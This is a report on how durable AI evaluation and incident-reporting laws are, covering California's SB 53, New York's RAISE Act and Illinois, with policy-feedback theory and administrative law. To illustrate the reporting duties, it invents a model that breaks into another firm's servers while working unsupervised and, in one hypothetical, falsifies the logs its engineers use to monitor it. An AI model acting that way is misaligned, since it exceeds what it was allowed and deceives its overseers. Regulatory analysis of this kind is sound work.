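# How durable mandatory AI evaluation and incident-reporting rules are once adopted

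## What the rules require and how their durability can be measured

Mandatory AI evaluation and incident-reporting laws require developers of advanced AI to test their models for dangerous capabilities and report serious incidents to a public authority. The American laws apply to frontier developers, the handful of companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one since 2025, and the European Union's AI Act imposes comparable duties. The United States has no federal equivalent. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* describes federal safeguards in late 2026 as largely voluntary, with several bipartisan bills on audits and incident reports not yet law.

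The state laws may not last. The Trump administration spent the year to November 2026 trying to override state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the administration's main attempts were an executive order, a policy framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute. The Justice Department also went to court over Colorado's AI Act. Then the November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). At a Washington panel in December, a state legislator, an industry lobbyist and a privacy advocate were still arguing over whether a national law should displace state laws (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

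### Two kinds of duty

"Evaluation" can mean testing a model or auditing its developer. A test measures what the model can do, such as talk a novice through making a nerve agent or break into a bank unaided. An audit checks whether the developer followed the safety procedures it published. Illinois will require audits from 2028, when each large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance with the state's AI safety act and its internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Such an auditor could pass a company whose model is dangerous if the company had followed its procedures. Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center draws a similar contrast between a draft American bill, which would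 make independent assessment compulsory, and the EU regime, which relies on the manufacturer's own declaration and treats general-purpose models separately.

Incident reporting is a legal duty to tell a public authority about specified harms, security breaches or losses of control within a set time. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) gave the usual reason for it in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*: even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every bad outcome, and regulators who learn of a harm can often act on it with powers they already have.

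An invented company, Larkfield, shows how the two duties fit together under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Larkfield has trained a model called Heron with 3 × 10^26 computing operations, and it took in $900 million last year. It exceeds the act's thresholds for a "frontier developer" (10^26 operations) and a "large" one ($500 million in annual revenue), so the full set of duties applies. It must publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" describing how it decides which capabilities are dangerous, how it assesses models for them and what it does when it finds them. The act doesn't list any tests, so the duty to evaluate comes from the company's obligation to follow its own framework.

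In February, Larkfield's staff and an outside laboratory test Heron. The model stays below the company's threshold for help with biological weapons but crosses the one for hacking, so Larkfield adds the restrictions its framework requires. It releases Heron on March 3 and the same day posts a transparency report summarising the risk assessments, their results and the outside evaluators' role. No official approves the release or has to see the results beforehand. Normally every three months, Larkfield sends California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models.

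In May, Heron breaks into another firm's servers while working unsupervised for a customer. The clean-up costs $40 million and nobody is hurt. On a plain reading of the act, Larkfield does not have to report this, because it fits none of the four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is death or injury from tampering with or theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and the second is death or injury from loss of control. The third is harm from a realised catastrophic risk, for which the threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

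On June 10 engineers discover an incident that does qualify for reporting. A copy of Heron used inside the company has been falsifying the logs they use to monitor it, outside any test meant to provoke such behaviour, and they judge that the risk of a catastrophe has risen materially. Larkfield now has 15 days, until June 25, to file a report with the Office of Emergency Services. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether internal use was involved. If the engineers had seen an imminent danger to life, they would have had 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* would allow 72 hours, until June 13, and sends the report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. In Illinois, reports go to the state's emergency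 management agency, according to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50.

The California office must review Larkfield's report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The public cannot get the report through a records request and sees only a yearly summary with the details anonymised and pooled. If Larkfield files nothing, the state's attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million.

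### The legal form of a rule

Duties like Larkfield's can have different legal bases. An executive order is a written instruction from a president or governor to the officials below them, and later holders of the office can change or revoke it. An agency rule is a binding regulation that a government body writes under powers a legislature has given it. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it normally stays in force until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. A voluntary commitment is a promise a company makes with no legal duty behind it.

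In practice, a single law can combine these forms. Under SB 53, a statute, the Office of Emergency Services may write regulations that let developers satisfy the reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard. The statute also lets the attorney general enforce a company's published framework, which used to be a voluntary commitment. But the company still writes the framework. Larkfield may revise its own at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so part of what the law requires of Larkfield can weaken without a legislative vote.

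### Five measures of durability

Durability here means how long a rule keeps five things after adoption: its legal force, its coverage, its content, its enforcement and officials' use of the information it produces. A rollback is any later act that repeals, narrows, delays or stops enforcing the rule, and it can affect any of the five. Checking only whether the law is still on the books is therefore a poor test of durability.

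Legal force is the simplest to record because it is mostly a matter of dates. Coverage, the number of developers and models the rule binds, is harder to interpret because it can change even when the law doesn't. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations covers more companies, and if two covered companies merge, the count drops without any rollback. Bommasani and colleagues urged lawmakers to include ways to adjust such thresholds, and California's Department of Technology must now recommend each year whether to update the definitions. A narrower definition can therefore be maintenance or a rollback, depending on which developers it no longer covers.

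Content means what a developer must test, publish and report, and how fast. A state can cut many of these duties and still have an AI law, as Colorado shows. In May 2026 its governor signed a replacement for the state's 2024 AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group quoted by Broadband Breakfast, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements.

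Enforcement covers staff, money and penalties, and some rules start out weak on it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more favorable, describing an approach that empowers government bodies to check companies' claims. The statute's text mostly supports the critics. It bans false statements and protects employees who speak up, but it doesn't provide for inspections or audits. Its penalty clause names only large developers, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report incidents but faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't. New York has given its office more secure funding, at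 least on paper, by charging large developers for its running costs.

Use is the hardest of the five to observe. Measuring it means finding out whether officials read the reports, pass them on, and ever do anything differently as a result. Ziosi and colleagues still count how to triage incident information among the design choices California faces as implementation begins.

Suppose a legislature adopts an incident-reporting rule, and a researcher checks on it six years later. By then the legislature has raised the revenue threshold and relaxed the deadline, and a budget committee has stopped funding the office.

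| Measure | At adoption | Six years later |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | In force | In force |
| Coverage | 10 companies | 4 companies |
| Content | Report within 15 days | Report within 30 days |
| Enforcement | 12 staff | No staff |
| Use | Staff read every report | Nobody reads them |

The five numbers are more informative when reported separately. A study that counts repeals would record this rule as fully intact. Scoring each row as a fraction of its starting value and averaging (1, 0.4, 0.5, 0 and 0) gives 0.38, which suggests that more than a third of the rule's strength remains. Both results are misleading if the rule was meant to get warnings to someone who could act on them, because the zero in the last row means it now achieves nothing, whatever the other rows preserve. A later government could still revive the rule by hiring a dozen people, without needing a majority for a new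 law.

The researcher must also decide which version of a law to measure from. A 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill, but the final act does not. This was a defeat for supporters of audits rather than a rollback, because the audits were never law. New York is harder to classify. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one under the same name. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that it narrowed the class of large developers by replacing a test based on computing power with one based on revenue. The maximum penalties had been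 $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*; they are now $1 million and $3 million. Counted from the first signing, that is a 90% cut within four months. But the governor had negotiated the amendment as part of the deal, and the law had not yet taken effect, so it seems fairer to measure from the amended text and treat the cut as a concession made to pass the law.

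### Survival and effect

Whether a rule survives is one question. Whether adopting it changes what exists later is another, and people often answer the first when they mean the second. Write $A$ for adopting a rule now and $R_{10}$ for having a rule of that kind in ten years. Survival concerns $P(R_{10} \mid A)$, the chance that the rule is there in ten years given that the legislature adopts it today. The effect of adoption is a difference:

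$$P(R_{10} \mid A) - P(R_{10} \mid \text{not } A)$$

A rule that is less likely to last can still make a bigger difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a popular rule has an 80% chance of lasting ten years, in a state that would have a 60% chance of ending up with something similar anyway. Adopting it now adds 20 percentage points to the chance that the state has such a rule in ten years. A contested rule with a 30% chance of lasting, in a state that would otherwise have a 5% chance of getting one, adds 25.

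Developers might well have done much of what some of these duties require without the statutes. The California Legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies signs of an emerging consensus around such frameworks across several state bills. But the Legislature also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and developers can stop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. Adoption can also have effects beyond the adopting state. Ziosi and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois, and if they are right, that effect would continue even if California repealed SB 53.

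A rule's age does not show why it has lasted. The rule may be entrenched, meaning it has become harder to remove than it was at adoption, or nobody may have tried to remove it yet.

No single kind of evidence answers all of these questions. Theory can explain why a rule might gain defenders or enemies, but it gives no rates. Legal analysis can establish what a later government would have to do to undo a rule, but not whether it will want to. Statistical studies of many laws can estimate a hazard rate, the chance that a rule still in force at the start of a year ends during that year. These studies mostly track legal force, so they would count the rule in the table as still in force. Histories of other regulated industries cover enforcement and use over decades, but they rest on a few selected cases. Surveys, lobbying records and votes show who supports AI rules today, but that support may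 change. The counterfactual question is the hardest to answer with any of these methods because it requires a comparison with similar places that did not adopt the rule, and such comparisons are scarce.

The record of AI rules themselves is directly relevant but very short. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on AI safety in 2023, and his successor has already rescinded it. Data sets built for AI policy do not yet fill the gap. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,233 governance instruments to score predictions of whether a measure passes, whom it affects and whether it helps or harms them, but not of how long it lasts. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. California's first yearly summary of incidents is also due in January 2027, and the first Illinois audits cannot begin until 2028.

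## Theory: how a rule can gain defenders or opponents

Once a law passes, some people begin to earn money from it, others spend money complying with it, and a few lose business. By the time a later government considers repeal, the people lobbying may not be the ones who fought over the original bill. Political scientists use the term "policy feedback" for the effect of an existing policy on the interests, beliefs and organisations that later determine whether it survives. This feedback can make a rule harder or easier to remove, depending on whether it creates support or opposition.

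The idea comes from E. E. Schattschneider's 1935 study of the American tariff, in a passage that opens Jordan and Moore's *The Quest for Durability* (2020). Schattschneider wrote that "new policies create a new politics". Tariffs sustained industries that depended on them, and those industries became "the fighting legions behind the policy". The losers adjusted, ran out of means to keep fighting, or went out of business, so on his account a policy can outlast its opponents without persuading any of them.

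Most later work has been about welfare. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) describes how programmes create "spoils" that their beneficiaries organise to protect, as American veterans did once they had Civil War pensions. It also explains how a programme can become hard to replace. Under American Social Security, today's workers pay for today's pensions, so switching to private savings would make one generation pay for both its parents' retirement and its own. Pierson gives this as one reason President Reagan could not restructure public pensions, while Margaret Thatcher, whose country had no mature scheme of the same kind, moved a good deal of provision to private pensions.

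If an AI testing rule were repealed, developers would stop filing and nobody would have to pay twice. Béland, Campbell and Weaver point out in *Policy Feedback* (2022) that governments can abandon some policies easily, especially those with visible costs and little physical or administrative infrastructure. AI rules mostly fit that description, so they need other defenders.

### Why regulation is a hard case

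A pension gives money to identifiable people, whereas an AI evaluation rule puts costs on a handful of companies and spreads a benefit (a lower chance of disaster) over everyone else. Jordan and Moore argue that regulation that distributes costs and benefits this way is more likely to attract hostile than supportive feedback. Climate policy is their main example, and they list the United States, Canada, Australia, Spain and Germany among the places where governments later cut such policies back.

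Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), explain why the public seldom defends a reform whose benefits are spread widely. Each person's stake is too small to be worth organising for, and public interest fades after the law passes, just when the companies that lost by it are preparing to fight it again. They argue that a reform can still reinforce itself if it changes the institutions that make policy, or if it gives service providers an income they want to protect.

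*Reforms at Risk* (Patashnik 2008) argues that the reforms that last are those that break up the existing arrangement of interests around a policy. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also changed the institutions by abolishing the board that had shielded airlines from competition. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks but left alone the way Congress writes tax bills, and lobbyists won new breaks. The state AI laws look more like the tax reform, because they add duties for companies but leave their money and political access intact, and there is no old agency to abolish.

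It is unclear how often policy feedback occurs. Pierson said nobody knew, and Jordan and Moore complain that researchers since then have mostly chosen policies already famous for lasting and traced them backwards. *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, by Galvin and Thurston, concludes that policies do not automatically create the conditions that protect them. Jordan and Moore also distinguish effects from feedback. If an audit firm hires thirty people because of a new law, that is an effect, and it becomes feedback only if the firm's lobbying later changes what happens to the law. Like earlier scholars, they want at least ten years of evidence. No state AI law is close to that age, so the mechanisms below are predictions.

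### Sunk compliance spending

Larkfield, the invented developer, can illustrate the arithmetic. Suppose an evaluation rule costs it $20 million to set up, for secure test systems, staff and record-keeping, and $5 million a year to run. The company plans over ten years without discounting. The rule is worth $b$ million dollars a year to it, perhaps because customers trust tested models more. Before adoption, Larkfield favours the rule only if the benefits exceed all the costs:

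$$10b > 20 + (10 \times 5), \quad \text{so} \quad b > 7$$

Once Larkfield has paid for set-up, repeal cannot bring the $20 million back. Only the running costs still count:

$$10b > 10 \times 5, \quad \text{so} \quad b > 5$$

| Yearly value of the rule, $b$ | Ten-year gain from adopting it | Ten-year gain from keeping it after set-up |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | −$70M | −$50M |
| $4M | −$30M | −$10M |
| $6M | −$10M | +$10M |
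| $8M | +$10M | +$30M |

The company prefers to keep the rule only in the third row. At $4 million it has much less reason to fight the rule but still prefers repeal, and if the rule is worth nothing to it, repeal would save $50 million. Sunk cost alone therefore makes a company want repeal less but doesn't make it defend the rule, so a company that does defend it must be getting some benefit from it every year.

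A company's attitude to the rule begins to change when it spends money on compliance, which may be months before the rule takes effect, even though nobody gains from the sunk spending itself. The best evidence of this would be that companies that fought the bill stop lobbying once they have paid for compliance, while similar companies that haven't yet paid continue. If every company stopped at once, fading attention would explain it just as well.

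Practice can lower the $5 million yearly cost. Pierson borrows from the economist Brian Arthur a list of conditions that lock in technologies: high set-up costs, learning, the advantage of doing what others do, and expectations about which option will win. If Larkfield learns to run its tests for $3 million a year, it will defend the rule at $b$ = 4. Alternatively, if Larkfield would spend $3 million of the $5 million on testing even without the law, keeping the rule costs it only $2 million a year. Opposition then falls, but the rule also has less effect, because most of the testing would happen without it.

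Companies that expect a rule to be repealed may avoid the investment that would have made them less opposed to it. Suppose Larkfield could hire consultants to handle compliance for $8 million a year instead of building its own system. Over ten years, building is cheaper, at $70 million against $80 million. But if the company expects repeal after four years, building costs $40 million and hiring costs $32 million. It therefore hires the consultants, has no sunk costs, and will defend the rule only if $b$ exceeds 8.

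Coate and Morris formalized a related argument in *Policy Persistence* (1999). In their model, people take costly steps to benefit from a policy and would then pay more to keep it. This extra pressure can preserve a policy that would not be adopted if it were not already in place. The model fits an audit firm that trains staff in order to profit from a compulsory audit better than it fits Larkfield, whose filing system is only a cost of obeying the rule.

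### Uncertainty about who gains

The sunk-cost argument depends on each company knowing what a rule is worth to it. Fernandez and Rodrik dropped that assumption in *Resistance to Reform* (1991), which shows how a majority of voters can reject an economic reform that would leave most voters better off. The same logic applies to an eleven-member trade association deciding whether to back an AI rule.

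Suppose that the rule would bring six members $5 million a year each and cost the other five $2 million each. Five members already know they are winners. The other six know only that one of them will gain and five will lose. For each of these six the expected result is a loss:

$$\frac{(1 \times 5) - (5 \times 2)}{6} \approx -0.83 \text{ million dollars a year}$$

The association votes six to five against the rule. If the legislature passes it anyway, the uncertain members learn whether they gain or lose from it, and the association votes six to five to keep it. The result changes only because the members know more, since their interests are the same in both votes.

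The same process can hurt a rule. Members who supported it because they expected to gain may discover that they lose, and a rule that passed easily can then face repeal. The model therefore implies a bias towards the status quo, because voters can undo a disappointing change after trying it but may never try a good one. For AI rules, it implies that early opposition is a poor guide to later opposition, which could be stronger or weaker. Evidence for this would be companies switching positions after their first year of compliance in line with their actual costs.

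### Advantage over smaller rivals

A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If compliance costs every developer $5 million a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company earning $50 million and 0.01% for one earning $50 billion. The large company may gain more from its smaller rival's difficulties than it pays to comply, in which case $b$ is positive even if the rule does nothing for safety. The gain begins as soon as the rival bears the cost, and large companies can anticipate it. If this mechanism operates, they should therefore support the bill as well as defend the law once it passes.

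The American frontier laws largely prevent this mechanism from working by exempting smaller companies. In California, a developer just under the revenue threshold has an advantage over Larkfield, which might respond by lobbying for a lower threshold rather than for repeal. Larger companies have an advantage only over other covered companies, because $5 million is about 0.6% of Larkfield's revenue but a negligible share of a much larger developer's. If the mechanism is at work, the largest developers should resist exemptions and the smallest covered ones should complain most. Support that doesn't vary with company size would be evidence against the mechanism.

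### Auditors who live by the rule

Audit firms are the clearest example of the service providers that Patashnik and Zelizer describe. If ten covered developers each pay $2 million a year for a compulsory audit, the market is worth $20 million a year. The fee is about 0.2% of Larkfield's revenue, while a firm that does only these audits depends on the rule for all of its revenue. A few specialist firms could therefore fight repeal harder than the developers fight for it, even though the developers have far more money.

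Auditors can do little to help a bill pass, because their trade hardly exists before adoption. Their income from audits starts only with the first contracts, which in Illinois means 2028. Until then, developers can lobby against the audit duty while almost nobody earns a living from it. After that, the signs that auditors are defending the rule would be a trade association, testimony against repeal, and requests for licensing rules that keep newcomers out.

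How hard auditors fight repeal will also depend on how much of their business comes from AI audits. A large accounting firm with a small AI practice would lose little. Auditors may also be reluctant to campaign publicly against developers, who choose and pay them.

### Officials and researchers who use the data

Government agencies can also come to lobby for the programmes they run. According to Skocpol's history, which Béland and colleagues summarise, the agency that paid Civil War pensions grew into one of the largest in the federal government and pressed for the pensions to expand. Béland and colleagues add that officials defend a programme when it is close to their agency's core mission and they have the resources to run it well, but let it decline when it is a distraction or when several agencies are fighting over it.

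By this reasoning, New York's law has better prospects than California's because it has a dedicated, separately funded office, while California's relies on an emergency-services agency with many other duties. Pierson considered this the least established part of the theory, and thought specialised skills would matter mainly where a government's task was intrusive and complex. That describes evaluating frontier models but may not describe logging incident reports.

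Researchers have less reason to defend reporting rules than it might seem. Reports become useful for research only after several years' worth have accumulated, and in California outside academics will see only the yearly summaries, so few careers will depend on the reports. Evidence of dependence would include other agencies building the reports into their own rules, officials asking for money to analyse them, and published research that could not continue without them.

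### Public expectations

The public may never notice any safety the rule produces, even though it benefits as soon as the rule starts working. Voters can reward a policy only if they can trace a visible result to it and then to someone responsible, a test that Béland and colleagues take from Pierson. When a developer prevents an attack by testing its model, voters have no visible result to trace. People may start to expect reporting only after it plainly helps in a prominent incident, and a disaster that happens despite the rule could just as easily persuade them that the rule is useless.

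Even benefits that people notice may not be enough to win a rule defenders. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, a study of opinion on the Affordable Care Act of 2010, Jacobs and Mettler argue that feedback effects are not universal and that other forces can offset them. If the public has come to expect a rule, polls should show stronger opposition to removing it than there was support for introducing it. High approval alone would not show this, since the rule may have been popular from the start.

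### How a rule makes enemies

Companies that have to pay to comply with a rule can organise against it. Pierson cites David Vogel's history of American business in the 1970s, when new regulation covered many industries at once. Executives who had seen each other as rivals found common interests and founded or revived organisations such as the Business Roundtable and the Chamber of Commerce. In *Limiting Policy Backlash*, Patashnik treats this kind of backlash as something a policy can itself create. A law aimed at a few frontier developers should provoke a narrower reaction than one covering every business that uses AI, although those developers are rich.

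Opposition can also grow after a rule is adopted. Jacobs and Weaver (2015) developed a theory of self-undermining policies, whose effects build pressure for their own removal. This can happen when organised groups face losses they did not foresee when they accepted the policy. Béland and colleagues give the example of American state clean-energy laws, which utilities and fossil-fuel companies resisted more strongly once they realised what the laws would cost them. An AI developer that ignored a computing threshold in 2025 because its models were too small could react the same way when its next training run exceeds that threshold.

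Jacobs and Weaver's theory also covers politicians who alarm voters about losses. In an example from Patashnik and Zelizer, Congress voted overwhelmingly in 1988 to extend Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, and charged the better-off among them up to $800 extra a year. Opponents falsely claimed that everyone would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year later. An opponent of an AI rule could similarly claim that it binds every start-up with a chatbot.

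A policy also becomes vulnerable when a plausible replacement appears. Dissatisfied officials start to look for alternatives, and supporters can no longer argue that the choice is between this rule and nothing. California already lets its emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard, so a weak federal standard could give officials a respectable reason to drop a stronger state one.

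A rule can lose some of its defenders and survive in a weaker form. Béland and colleagues report that European support for biofuels began with a coalition of farmers, manufacturers and environmental groups. Once the damage to land use and food prices became clearer, part of the coalition turned against the policy. The EU reduced its support but did not end it, because other members of the coalition still had a reason to defend it.

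### Designing a rule to last

Legislators could try to design a rule so that chosen groups will later defend it. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) complain that policy analysts usually ask whether a proposal can pass and rarely ask whether it will build a constituency afterwards. Jordan and Moore list features that might help build one: long-term targets, independent agencies, regular reports that make benefits visible, and standards that force companies to invest early.

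The sunk-cost example implies that a rule can gain defenders by making firms invest early. If Larkfield values the rule at $6 million a year, it opposes the rule until it has paid for set-up and defends it afterwards. If there is a long gap between passage and the effective date, Larkfield remains an opponent throughout. Delay can help with groups that aren't paying attention, as when a government raises the pension age for people decades from retirement. But frontier developers have lawyers reading the bills, so they are likely to use the delay to fight the rule.

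If a rule is too rigid, nobody can update an outdated computing threshold. Jordan and Moore therefore pair durability devices with flexible ones, such as monitoring and scheduled reviews. But a scheduled review also gives a hostile government a chance to weaken the rule. Legislators often have little freedom to plan any of this, because the compromises they need to pass a bill determine its details.

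### Evaluation and incident reporting compared

Suppose incident reporting costs Larkfield $500,000 to set up and $200,000 a year to run. Larkfield will favour adoption if the rule is worth more than $250,000 a year to it. Once it has paid for set-up, it will defend the rule if it is worth more than $200,000 a year. Paying for set-up therefore changes its position only if the rule's value falls between those two figures, a range of $50,000 compared with $2 million for evaluation. A reporting rule will convert almost no companies, but it gives them little reason to pay for a campaign against it.

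| | Compulsory testing and audit | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year cost to Larkfield (invented) | $70M | $2.5M |
| People whose income depends on the rule | Auditors, test laboratories | Very few |
| People who use the results | Officials, customers, insurers | Officials and researchers, thinly spread |
| Most likely opponents | Developers just above the threshold | Developers that have had an embarrassing incident |
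| Most likely form of rollback | Repeal, narrower coverage or weaker tests | Empty posts and unread reports |

The reporting figures exclude the consequences of having an incident to report. An incident may expose a company to a lawsuit or a difficult meeting with regulators, and no company knows beforehand whether it will have one. As in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, experience resolves that uncertainty. After a few years, most developers may have filed nothing and feel indifferent, while one or two have strong reasons to want the reporting duty repealed.

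Reporting rules are therefore more likely than evaluation rules to keep their legal force, though the reason is partly discouraging. Jordan and Moore relay the suggestion that a policy can last simply because it achieves too little to be worth fighting. Governments can also cut a policy without provoking much opposition. A review published by the Independent Institute summarises the tactics that Pierson found in British and American welfare cuts: hiding or delaying the losses, dividing the people who would suffer them, and compensating the most popular of those people. Leaving three posts vacant in a reporting office, for example, would be a cut that few people noticed. Evaluation rules have a better chance of attracting defenders who would notice a cut, but developers also have far more to gain by fighting those rules.

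### The capture objection

The companies most able to defend a rule may also reshape it. Economists and political scientists call this regulatory capture. Pierson describes one way it happens: a government intervenes in an industry, finds that success depends on information and skilled people the industry controls, and so comes to depend on the companies it is supposed to supervise. AI evaluation closely fits this pattern, because developers have the models, the computing power and many of the people who know how to test the models.

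The sunk-cost arithmetic shows why a company that supports a rule may also try to capture it. Larkfield defends the rule when its value exceeds its running cost, and lobbying can change both numbers. If $b$ is 4, Larkfield wants repeal while the rule costs $5 million a year, but would rather keep the rule if it can cut the cost to $3 million by replacing outside tests with a questionnaire. It might then tell legislators, truthfully, that it supports mandatory evaluation. The rule would have the same name, legal force and coverage, but would no longer require outside tests. Auditors may not object, because their income depends much more on the audit being compulsory than on it being hard to pass.

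This is a serious reason to doubt that company support is good news, but the support may still have some value. Even a weakened rule can preserve a staffed office, a legal power to demand documents and a habit of filing reports, and a later government could tighten it more easily than write a new one. The rule's other defenders may also want different things than developers do. Officials who would have to answer for an accident and insurers who would pay for it have reasons to prefer difficult tests.

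The amendments a company supports or opposes would reveal more about its motives than its public statements. A company that opposes both repeal and every attempt to weaken the tests is defending the rule's content. If it opposes repeal but lobbies for self-assessment, longer deadlines and fewer outside inspectors, capture is the better explanation. A company that supports strict tests and also wants them applied to much smaller rivals would be harder to judge, since it could be motivated by safety, commercial advantage, or both.

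## Legal analysis: what a later government must do to undo a rule

A rule with few defenders can still last if it is hard enough to remove. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, must report critical safety incidents to a public authority within 15 days, and a new government wants to end that duty. How hard this is depends mostly on the duty's legal form. The times below are rough estimates for a government that is in a hurry and already has the votes.

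| Legal form of the duty | Who must agree | Steps | Shortest plausible time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | Sign an order revoking it | One day |
| Agency rule | The agency and White House reviewers | Publish a proposal, take comments, answer them, issue a final repeal, defend it in court | About six months, plus any lawsuit |
| Agency rule from the last months of a presidency | A majority of each chamber and the new president | Pass a resolution of disapproval | A few weeks |
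| Federal statute | A House majority, 60 senators and the president | Pass a repealing statute | Weeks with broad agreement, years without it |
| State statute, repealed by the state | Both state chambers and the governor | Pass a repealing statute | Weeks, if the legislature is sitting |
| State statute, displaced by Congress | A House majority, 60 senators and the president | Pass a federal statute that pre-empts it | Weeks with broad agreement, years without it |

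A rule set by executive order is the easiest to undo. President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, Executive Order 14110, on the day he returned to office. If an agency has already written a regulation to carry out such an order, the regulation stays in force until the agency repeals it.

A federal statute gives a rule the most protection against repeal. A repeal bill would usually need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, because a minority can otherwise block it by filibuster. A president who opposes the repeal can also veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. These same obstacles have helped keep Congress from passing an AI reporting law.

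A state statute is easier to repeal when the state's politics change. California would need only simple majorities and the governor's signature, although the repeal would normally take effect the following January. Colorado replaced its AI Act two years after passing it. Congress can also displace all the state laws at once, a danger that federal laws do not face.

### Reasons a court will accept

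A president cannot repeal an agency rule just by signing an order. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency that wants to repeal a rule must normally publish the proposal, invite public comments, respond to the significant ones and explain its decision. People harmed by the repeal can then sue, and a court can set the repeal aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious".

The Supreme Court applied that test to a repeal in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Carter administration had ordered car makers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. The Reagan administration cancelled the order in 1981, reasoning that most manufacturers planned to fit belts that drivers could detach. Insurance companies, which paid for the injuries, sued. The Court held that an agency must justify repealing a rule by the same standard as adopting one, and that this agency had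 failed to do so because it never considered requiring airbags alone. In 1984 the government reinstated the rule in modified form, with a provision that it would lapse if enough states passed seat-belt laws.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) made reversals somewhat easier. The broadcasting regulator had started to penalise isolated swear words after years of tolerating them, and the Supreme Court upheld the change five to four. An agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons, but it does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must give a more detailed explanation if it contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if the old policy created serious reliance interests, meaning stakes that people acquired by planning around the policy staying in place.

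In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Court set aside the first Trump administration's decision to end a programme that protected about 700,000 people who had come to the country as children from deportation. It ruled five to four again, partly because the department had not considered how people had relied on the programme when they enrolled in degrees, took jobs and started businesses. Chief Justice Roberts added that the department could weigh those interests and still decide that other concerns mattered more. An agency must therefore address reliance interests, but a careful agency can usually justify overriding them.

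Lawsuits may do little to protect an incident-reporting rule from repeal. Larkfield spent $500,000 setting up its reporting system, but it is unlikely to sue to keep the rule. An insurer that uses the reports to set premiums would have a better claim, as would an audit firm that had hired staff for a compulsory audit. If the reports are confidential, members of the public may struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require to hear a case. Evaluation rules are better protected because more people earn a living from them.

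An agency can make its rule harder to repeal by recording the evidence for it. Suppose it documents eight serious incidents that developers had kept quiet. Under *Fox*, a successor that claims voluntary reporting works well would have to explain why it believes this despite those eight cases.

### How often rollbacks lose in court

The Institute for Policy Integrity, a research centre at New York University's law school, tracked court challenges to agency actions under the first Trump administration. It counted an action as unsuccessful if a court ruled against the agency or the agency withdrew the action after someone sued. By that measure, the administration lost more than three-quarters of roughly 250 cases. By contrast, researchers usually put the success rate of earlier administrations at about 70%.

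The three-in-four figure is not the chance that an AI rule would survive an attempt at repeal. The count includes immigration and health policies as well as deregulation. It leaves out rollbacks that nobody challenged, and opponents tend to sue where they expect to win. Many of the losses came from haste, such as skipping the comment period, which an agency can correct on a second attempt.

The first-term rate may also be a poor guide to the second term. In April 2025 Trump told agencies to skip notice and comment, where the law allows an exception, when repealing rules they considered unlawful. Two months later, in *Trump v. CASA*, the Supreme Court restricted lower courts' power to block a federal policy nationwide, although it left open their power to set aside agency rules. Any count for the second term is provisional while appeals continue. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts no longer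 defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which makes it harder for an agency to defend either an ambitious AI rule or a repeal that depends on a new reading of the law.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a recent agency rule without giving reasons. It can do so by simple majority, with no filibuster, if the president signs. Congress has 60 days in session to act, and the period restarts for a new Congress, so an incoming government can usually cancel rules issued as far back as the previous August. Congress used the act to cancel one rule before 2017, 16 during Trump's first term, three in 2021 and at least 16 in 2025.

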